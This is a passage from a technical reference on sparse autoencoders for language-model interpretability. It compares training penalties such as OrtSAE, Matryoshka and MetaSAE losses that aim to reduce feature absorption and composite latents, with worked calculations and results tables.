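At the middle width, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those words, and each contained some of the general "a" direction. The "ab" latent was roughly 0.85 × "ab" + 0.36 × "a". This decomposition uses directions from the widest dictionary, so it assumes that those directions are the true features. The shares of words in the table don't depend on that assumption.

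Because width and budget both increase between the last two rows, Peng and colleagues trained additional dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents, all with the budget of 128 used for the widest. The dip disappeared, and they concluded that too small a budget may be the main cause of feature splitting. This fits the calculation for pets, in which composites beat separate latents only when the family has one active latent. The control did not include a width of 2,048, so it could have missed a dip confined to widths between those tested.

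However, a budget of 128 reduced the persistence of the 4,096 Gemini directions from 72.6% to 58.7%, and that of the Nemotron directions from 69.4% to 63.6%. The best budget therefore seems to depend on the width and on whether the goal is to detect broad categories or to find directions that reappear in larger dictionaries.

The widest Gemini dictionary also contained many parents that were active together with their children. Peng and colleagues searched for latents that were active on most of another latent's texts but also on many others, and found 114,762 parent–child pairs. One chain ran from food to potatoes to hash browns. If absorption had been complete, the parents would have been inactive on their children's texts. The search doesn't show how often absorption occurred elsewhere, because a fully absorbed pair would not meet its criteria.

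### Penalised and fixed sparsity

These results can differ from Dorrell's finding that L1 training on unlimited latents ends with one latent for every ray of activations, because the two losses differ. Dorrell's loss grows with every unit of activation. The TopK autoencoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trains on the squared error alone, so using every available slot adds no penalty.

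In the earlier example of a token with A at strength 1 and B at strength 0.6, the composite can work alone, with some error, or the latent for A can add the remainder. The amounts below show how much each option adds to the loss. They were calculated for this reference, assuming perpendicular directions and ignoring shrinkage.

| Objective | Separate latents | Composite and remainder | Composite alone |
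|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 1.60λ | 1.25λ | 1.13λ + 0.08 |
| L0 penalty | 2λ | 2λ | λ + 0.08 |
| Two free slots | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| One free slot | 0.36 | not possible | 0.08 |

An L1 penalty favours using the composite however small λ is. An L0 penalty favours using the composite by itself only if λ is above 0.08. The composite has no advantage when two slots are free, but it has a large advantage when only one is. This advantage leads to the mixed latents that *Sparse but Wrong* found when L0 was too low.

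The one-latent-per-ray limit is also consistent with the uniqueness theorem. A finite sample of N activations lies on at most N rays, so it is never rich in the theorem's sense, and N latents can describe it exactly with a budget of one active latent per activation. As N grows, many rays become almost parallel, and the isometry condition eventually fails for any fixed γ.

When two slots are free, separate latents and the composite with a remainder tie in the table, so squared error does not rule out the three-latent code. Only the isometry condition rules it out, and ordinary TopK training doesn't enforce that condition.

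Checking the condition directly is not feasible, because a dictionary with 4,096 latents and a budget of 40 has about 10¹⁷⁰ groups of 80 latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) instead examines groups that the data tends to activate together. For each group, it sums the squared cosines between different latents, counting each pair in both directions, and divides by the group's size. The result is zero if all the latents in the group are perpendicular.

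A TopK dictionary for layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, scored 0.183. Random directions in the same 768 dimensions would score about 0.103, by a calculation made for this reference, so the trained latents overlapped more than chance. A group of 80 latents that contained A, B and their composite would violate the isometry condition completely, yet those three would add only 0.025 to the score. Every group could therefore contain a few composites and the average could still be low.

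### Beyond embedding models

Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model reads and updates for every token, as a natural next place to test their predictions. Most of the autoencoders discussed in this reference describe activations inside a language model, not embeddings of whole texts. These activations could differ from text embeddings in how many features they contain and how freely the features' strengths vary, and both properties affect whether the theory applies.

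The evidence from language models is mixed. When Nelson and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M from different seeds, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but only about 40% of the latents active in either dictionary were active in both. They also prove that two encoders with identical dictionaries can activate different latents and be equally accurate. Persistent directions alone would therefore not show that a residual-stream dictionary describes each token consistently.

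*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examined how reliably latents respond to texts similar to those that usually activate them. For the layer-12 residual stream of Gemma 2-2B, average reliability was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents but 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The drop remained after accounting for how common the latents were, so an increase in rare latents does not fully explain it. But reliability rose with L0, as the theory predicts if the dictionaries had too few active latents. The measurement doesn't track individual latents from one width to the next, so it doesn't test whether they persist.

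Some of the material for such a test exists. *Gemma Scope* (2024) provides residual-stream dictionaries for two sizes of Gemma 2 at every power of two from 16,384 to 524,288 latents. Across these widths, the weight of the sparsity penalty is constant, but the number of active latents is not held fixed. If broad features disappeared from the wider dictionaries, the penalty could be the cause, so the result would not refute the recovery principle. A cleaner test would train TopK autoencoders on the same activations and vary the width and the number of active latents separately.

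Even if the dictionaries matched, the persistent latents might not be separate features. The theory requires feature strengths to vary freely, but the experiments on embedding models did not measure how the strengths of co-occurring features vary. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" usually had a nearly fixed ratio, a "blue square" latent could persist across widths, seeds and training data without being atomic.

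## Training penalties that discourage composite directions

A composite latent's decoder direction resembles the directions of the features it combines. Researchers have used this resemblance to detect composites and to discourage them during training. The best-tested methods cut absorption by more than half, with a small loss of reconstruction accuracy. There is less evidence that they remove composites of independent features, and a penalty on similar directions can distort correct latents if related features have similar directions. A penalty on description length, measured in bits, avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on angles.

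### Taking decoder directions apart

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE to reconstruct the decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small dictionary. There were more than 20 directions for each of the meta-SAE's own latents, or meta-latents, so it could not memorise them and had to learn parts that many of them share. For example, meta-latents for individual colours and shapes can reconstruct the directions for "blue square", "blue circle" and "red square" from two parts each.

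The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents per direction, far more than chance. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of a random direction in 768 dimensions, according to a calculation made for this reference. Training the 2,304 directions would raise that figure, but it would stay far below 55%.

GPT-4o-mini could also usually identify a latent from descriptions of its parts. Leask and colleagues gave it descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, and a single part such as "sports" could rule out most of them.

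The latent for Albert Einstein, which the meta-SAE split into six parts, fits well with the argument that sparsity penalties favor composite latents. If six perpendicular, equally strong features were present at every mention of Einstein, using one latent for their sum would reduce L0 from 6 to 1 and L1 by 59%.

But this decomposition doesn't show that the saving produced the latent. The meta-SAE's training data contain no tokens, so its output can't show whether the latents for "German" and "scientist" switch off when the Einstein latent is active. The model itself might also represent Einstein with a direction close to those of related ideas. Two features with a cosine of ½ look the same as two composites that share one of their two parts. Some parts also look more like associations than features of the token. For example, the latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones,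 operating systems and Californian cities.

Leask and colleagues also found that the meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar width. We would expect this if wide dictionaries combine the latents of narrow ones, but averaging in the narrow dictionary could produce similar cosines. A narrow dictionary's latent that averages two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, the same as a composite has with its components.

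A meta-SAE can also miss composites. Each meta-latent contributed to about 85 directions on average, so a component that appears in only two or three directions is unlikely to get its own meta-latent.

### A penalty on similar directions

Till's post *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* proposed adding a term to the training loss:

μ × (sum over all pairs of latents of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|)

where μ is the weight of the new penalty. The composite still reduces L1 by as much as before, but its direction now has a price. By a calculation made for this reference, a composite of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so adding it to their separate latents raises the penalty by 1.41μ. It saves 0.59λ on each joint token, ignoring shrinkage. The composite therefore lowers the total loss only if the co-occurrence rate q is above 2.4μ/λ. Absorption involves only one similar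 pair of directions, so its threshold is half as high, at 1.2μ/λ.

The penalty has to apply to the decoder. In the three-latent code, the composite's encoder direction (a + b) is perpendicular to those of the other two latents (a − b and b − a), so a penalty on encoder directions would not detect the composite's resemblance to those latents.

A reader of the post tried a variant on a one-layer model with a dictionary of 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 rose from about 17 to 18. Till had suggested that a large loss of accuracy would count against the assumption that features are nearly perpendicular, so the small drop was mildly encouraging.

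The number of pairs is a practical obstacle. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has 2.1 billion of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, avoid most of this work by splitting the latents at random into groups of 8,192 at each training step. Within each group, they find every latent's nearest neighbour and add

γ × (average over latents of [largest cosine with another latent in the group]²)

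to the loss of a BatchTopK autoencoder, with γ = 0.25. Squaring makes the penalty much heavier for close pairs than for slightly similar ones, as Till had also suggested. With eight groups, a composite and a given ingredient share a group in only about one step in eight, but over a long training run that still pushes them apart.

Comparing each latent only with its nearest neighbour affects more than speed. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) instead penalises the sum of squared inner products over all pairs. This discourages crowding in general but does not single out composites. When a dictionary has more latents than dimensions, the sum is smallest whenever the directions cover the space evenly, whether or not some of them are composites. For example, four latents in a plane along u, v, u + v and u − v give a sum of 2, and so do two copies each of u and v.

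On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 70, Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption than with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. They also trained a meta-SAE on each dictionary and used its explained variance as a "composition rate", which was 15% lower. Automated interpretability scores were about the same.

Some ordinary latents are close to sums of latents from the new dictionary. A latent for "Queen" splits into a narrower "Queen" latent and one for royal titles, and a latent for "jaw" splits into latents for "jaw", the mouth and the letters "aw". These look more like absorption than composites of independent features, since the word "jaw" always relates to the mouth and contains those letters.

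About 9% of the new dictionary's latents had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every latent in the ordinary dictionary, while 1.5% of the ordinary dictionary's latents were that dissimilar to every latent in the new one. Till predicted that the penalty would free latents to represent missing features, and some of the 9% could be doing so. However, a penalty on similarity also favours isolated directions whether or not they are features.

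### When related features have similar directions

The main objection is that it may be useful for a model to store related features close together. Till warned that too heavy a penalty might then make true features harder to find. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes an autoencoder for features that are perpendicular across the levels of a hierarchy but may overlap within a level. If "cat" and "dog" overlap in this way, a uniform penalty penalizes a pair of latents that represents them correctly.

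Penalizing similarity between latent directions can distort them when the features themselves are not orthogonal. For example, if two features have a cosine of ½, their directions are 60 degrees apart. If the penalty pushes their latents to 90 degrees apart, each latent's direction moves 15 degrees away from its feature. A token with only the first feature, at strength 1, then needs both latents for exact reconstruction, at activations of 0.97 and 0.26, so the second latent is weakly active even though its feature is absent. If only one latent can be active, the reconstruction loses 6.7% of the feature's squared length.

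With a spare latent, the autoencoder can instead rebuild both features exactly from three perpendicular latents, for "pet", "cat-specific" and "dog-specific", with two active for each feature. A penalty that favors this solution undoes absorption if the model forms each feature by adding a pet feature to a more specific one. If the model just has two similar directions, the "pet" latent represents a parent feature that the model doesn't have. The decoder directions are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence about how the model uses those directions.

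In the dictionaries from *OrtSAE*, the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour fell almost to the level of random directions, so few close pairs can have remained. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, but this doesn't rule out that the dictionaries represent related features through an invented parent. With 70 active latents per token, a dictionary may be able to do so without losing much accuracy.

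### Making part of the dictionary work alone

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, leave the angles free and change the reconstruction term. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and minimise

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

where each reconstruction uses only the latents up to a certain point. In their main experiment, the five reconstructions used the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The encoder computes each activation once, and all five reconstructions share it.

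Suppose "dog" is in the first group of latents and "labrador" in the last. If the "dog" latent switched off on labradors, the first four reconstructions would all lack the dog direction. For features of strength 1, this would add 4 to the summed error on every labrador token. This absorption would free a slot for another active latent, but if that latent removed an error of 0.1 from each of the five reconstructions, the benefit would be at most 0.5. Similarly, the earlier latents for "blue" and "square" must stay on for the narrower reconstructions, so a late "blue square" latent has nothing to add.

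This protection only works across groups. If a composite and its ingredients are all in the last group, every reconstruction includes either all of them or none. That group has 34,816 latents, 53% of the dictionary, and the composites of rare features would most likely be there. Martin-Linares and Ling also note that latents within one level can still be redundant or composed. To address this, they repeatedly retrain the dictionary and keep the latents that contribute most to the language model's predictions, which left a core of 197 after seven rounds. This criterion uses evidence about the model, but a composite that improves predictions could also meet it.

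Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, both trained on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. In a separate comparison of dictionaries with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in the BatchTopK directions.

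Korznikov and colleagues compared all three designs on layer 20 of two models, with an L0 of 70:

| Model and autoencoder | Activation variance explained | Composition rate | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
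| Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

Matryoshka training removes more absorption, while OrtSAE preserves reconstruction better. Their composition rates are nearly equal, but the Matryoshka rate is better evidence of reduced composition because the Matryoshka loss has no term for angles. OrtSAE directly penalises similar directions, and a meta-SAE can explain little of a dictionary without them, so OrtSAE's composition rate would fall even if the new directions were meaningless. The lower Matryoshka rate could still come entirely from less absorption, because an absorbing latent also shares a direction with its parent.

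The main drawback of Matryoshka training is hedging, in which a latent takes on part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Chanin and colleagues point out that the first group suffers from hedging because it is in effect a narrow autoencoder. When they gave the narrower reconstructions less weight, a compound factor of about 0.75 did better than both equal weights and an ordinary autoencoder on three kinds of test, including one for feature splitting. Bussmann and colleagues had tried reweighting in proportion to the number of new latents in each group, and found that absorption got worse.

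Training also takes longer, by about 50% in Bussmann and colleagues' experiments and 15% in Korznikov and colleagues' measurements. Korznikov and colleagues' faster variant of OrtSAE, which computes its penalty every fifth step, increases training time by 4% to 11%.

### Penalising directions that a second autoencoder can rebuild

In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson turns the meta-SAE from a test into a part of training. The main autoencoder's loss gains the term

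weight × (average over latents of exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²))

where d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction dᵢ, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. A perfectly rebuilt direction scores 1. With σ² = 1, a direction of which the meta-SAE rebuilds nothing scores 0.37. Training alternates between ten steps for the main autoencoder, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps for the meta-SAE on the updated directions.

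Two similar latents incur little of this penalty if the meta-SAE has no parts from which to rebuild them. Levinson considers this more sensitive to meaning than treating all pairs alike. But the penalty depends only on how well the meta-SAE rebuilds a direction, not on how many parts it uses. If the meta-SAE has learned "blue" and "square", it rebuilds a "blue" latent from one part and a "blue square" latent from two, and both score 1. The penalty therefore also applies to correct latents whose directions many others share.

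The main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents, 1,800 meta-latents and an L0 of 64. Levinson measured how strongly each pair of latents is correlated in being on or off, and averaged the absolute values over all pairs. The changes below are relative to the same autoencoder without the penalty:

| Penalty weight | σ² | Squared error | Mean co-occurrence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
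| 0.1 | 3.0 | +1.8% | −3.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | +9.3% | −7.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | +13.1% | +3.8% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | +19.6% | +2.8% |

In the second setting, which Levinson selected, automated interpretability scores rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248. These scores measure how well a language model can use a latent's description to tell real examples from altered ones. The average gain was statistically clear, but only 51.6% of matched latents improved. On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the score by 8.6%, but those autoencoders had not finished training.

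The 7.5% reduction may overstate the effect. The baseline had a mean correlation of 0.00227, while four other autoencoders trained without the penalty averaged about 0.00215. Compared with those four, the reduction would be about 2%, which is still larger than the variation among them.

A lower correlation between latents is also doubtful evidence that composites are gone. In a calculation made for this reference, A and B are each present on 10% of tokens and together on 5%, which gives their separate latents a correlation of 0.44. The three-latent code has latents for A alone, B alone and both together. These are never active at the same time, and each pair has a correlation of −0.05. Replacing a composite with separate latents therefore raises the correlation between latents when the features are correlated, and lowers it only when they are close to independent.

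This makes the failure at the largest penalty weight harder to interpret. Levinson attributes the higher correlation to the penalty forcing directions apart even where their similarity reflects real structure in the data. This is the same objection raised earlier against geometric penalties. Splitting composites of correlated features could also raise the correlation, but the 13% to 20% increase in squared error suggests that the penalty did real damage.

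The examples in *MetaSAEs* concern a different problem from composites. One latent in Gemma responded to cookies as food and to cookies in web browsers, and training with the penalty produced separate latents for the two senses. The original latent represented either sense, whereas a "blue square" latent represents blue and square occurring together. Merging two senses that never occur on the same token does not make the code sparser, so splitting them is little evidence that the penalty would also split "blue square".

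### Frequent pairs under angles and under bits

If a penalty counts the bits needed for each dictionary entry, a pair keeps its own latent when that latent shortens the message by more bits than its entry adds. Geometric penalties also have a frequency threshold, because a composite latent is penalized once but helps on every token where the pair occurs. With Levinson's selected setting, a fully decomposable latent adds at most about 0.000009 more to the loss than one that the meta-SAE cannot reconstruct at all. If the slot freed by using one latent instead of two reduced the error on each of those tokens by 0.001, or about 1% of the baseline error, a composite would still lower the total loss for any pair present on more than 0.9% of tokens.

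However, the two kinds of penalty select different pairs. The comparison below, calculated for this reference, uses Till's penalty with μ = 0.01λ, which puts the threshold at 2.4% of tokens. The penalty in bits assumes a per-latent code and 6,144 bits per dictionary entry, as before.

| Pair | Tokens with both | Under L1 and Till's penalty | Under a charge in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features, each on 30% of tokens | 9% | composite | separate latents |
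| Features each on 0.1% of tokens, together 100 times as often as by chance | 0.01% | separate latents | composite, after about 12 million tokens |

Till's penalty keeps a composite latent for the common pair, even though neither feature predicts the other. It removes the composite for the rare pair, even though those features are strongly related. More data doesn't change this, because the reduction in L1 and the threshold are both per-token averages. With a description-length penalty, measured in bits, enough data can justify a composite for any strongly related pair, however rare.

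If the model stores "cat" and "dog" 60 degrees apart, a penalty measured in bits also doesn't push their dictionary directions away from that angle, since every direction takes the same number of bits. Till's penalty is better for nested features, because absorption increases it by 0.71μ but doesn't increase the dictionary's description length.
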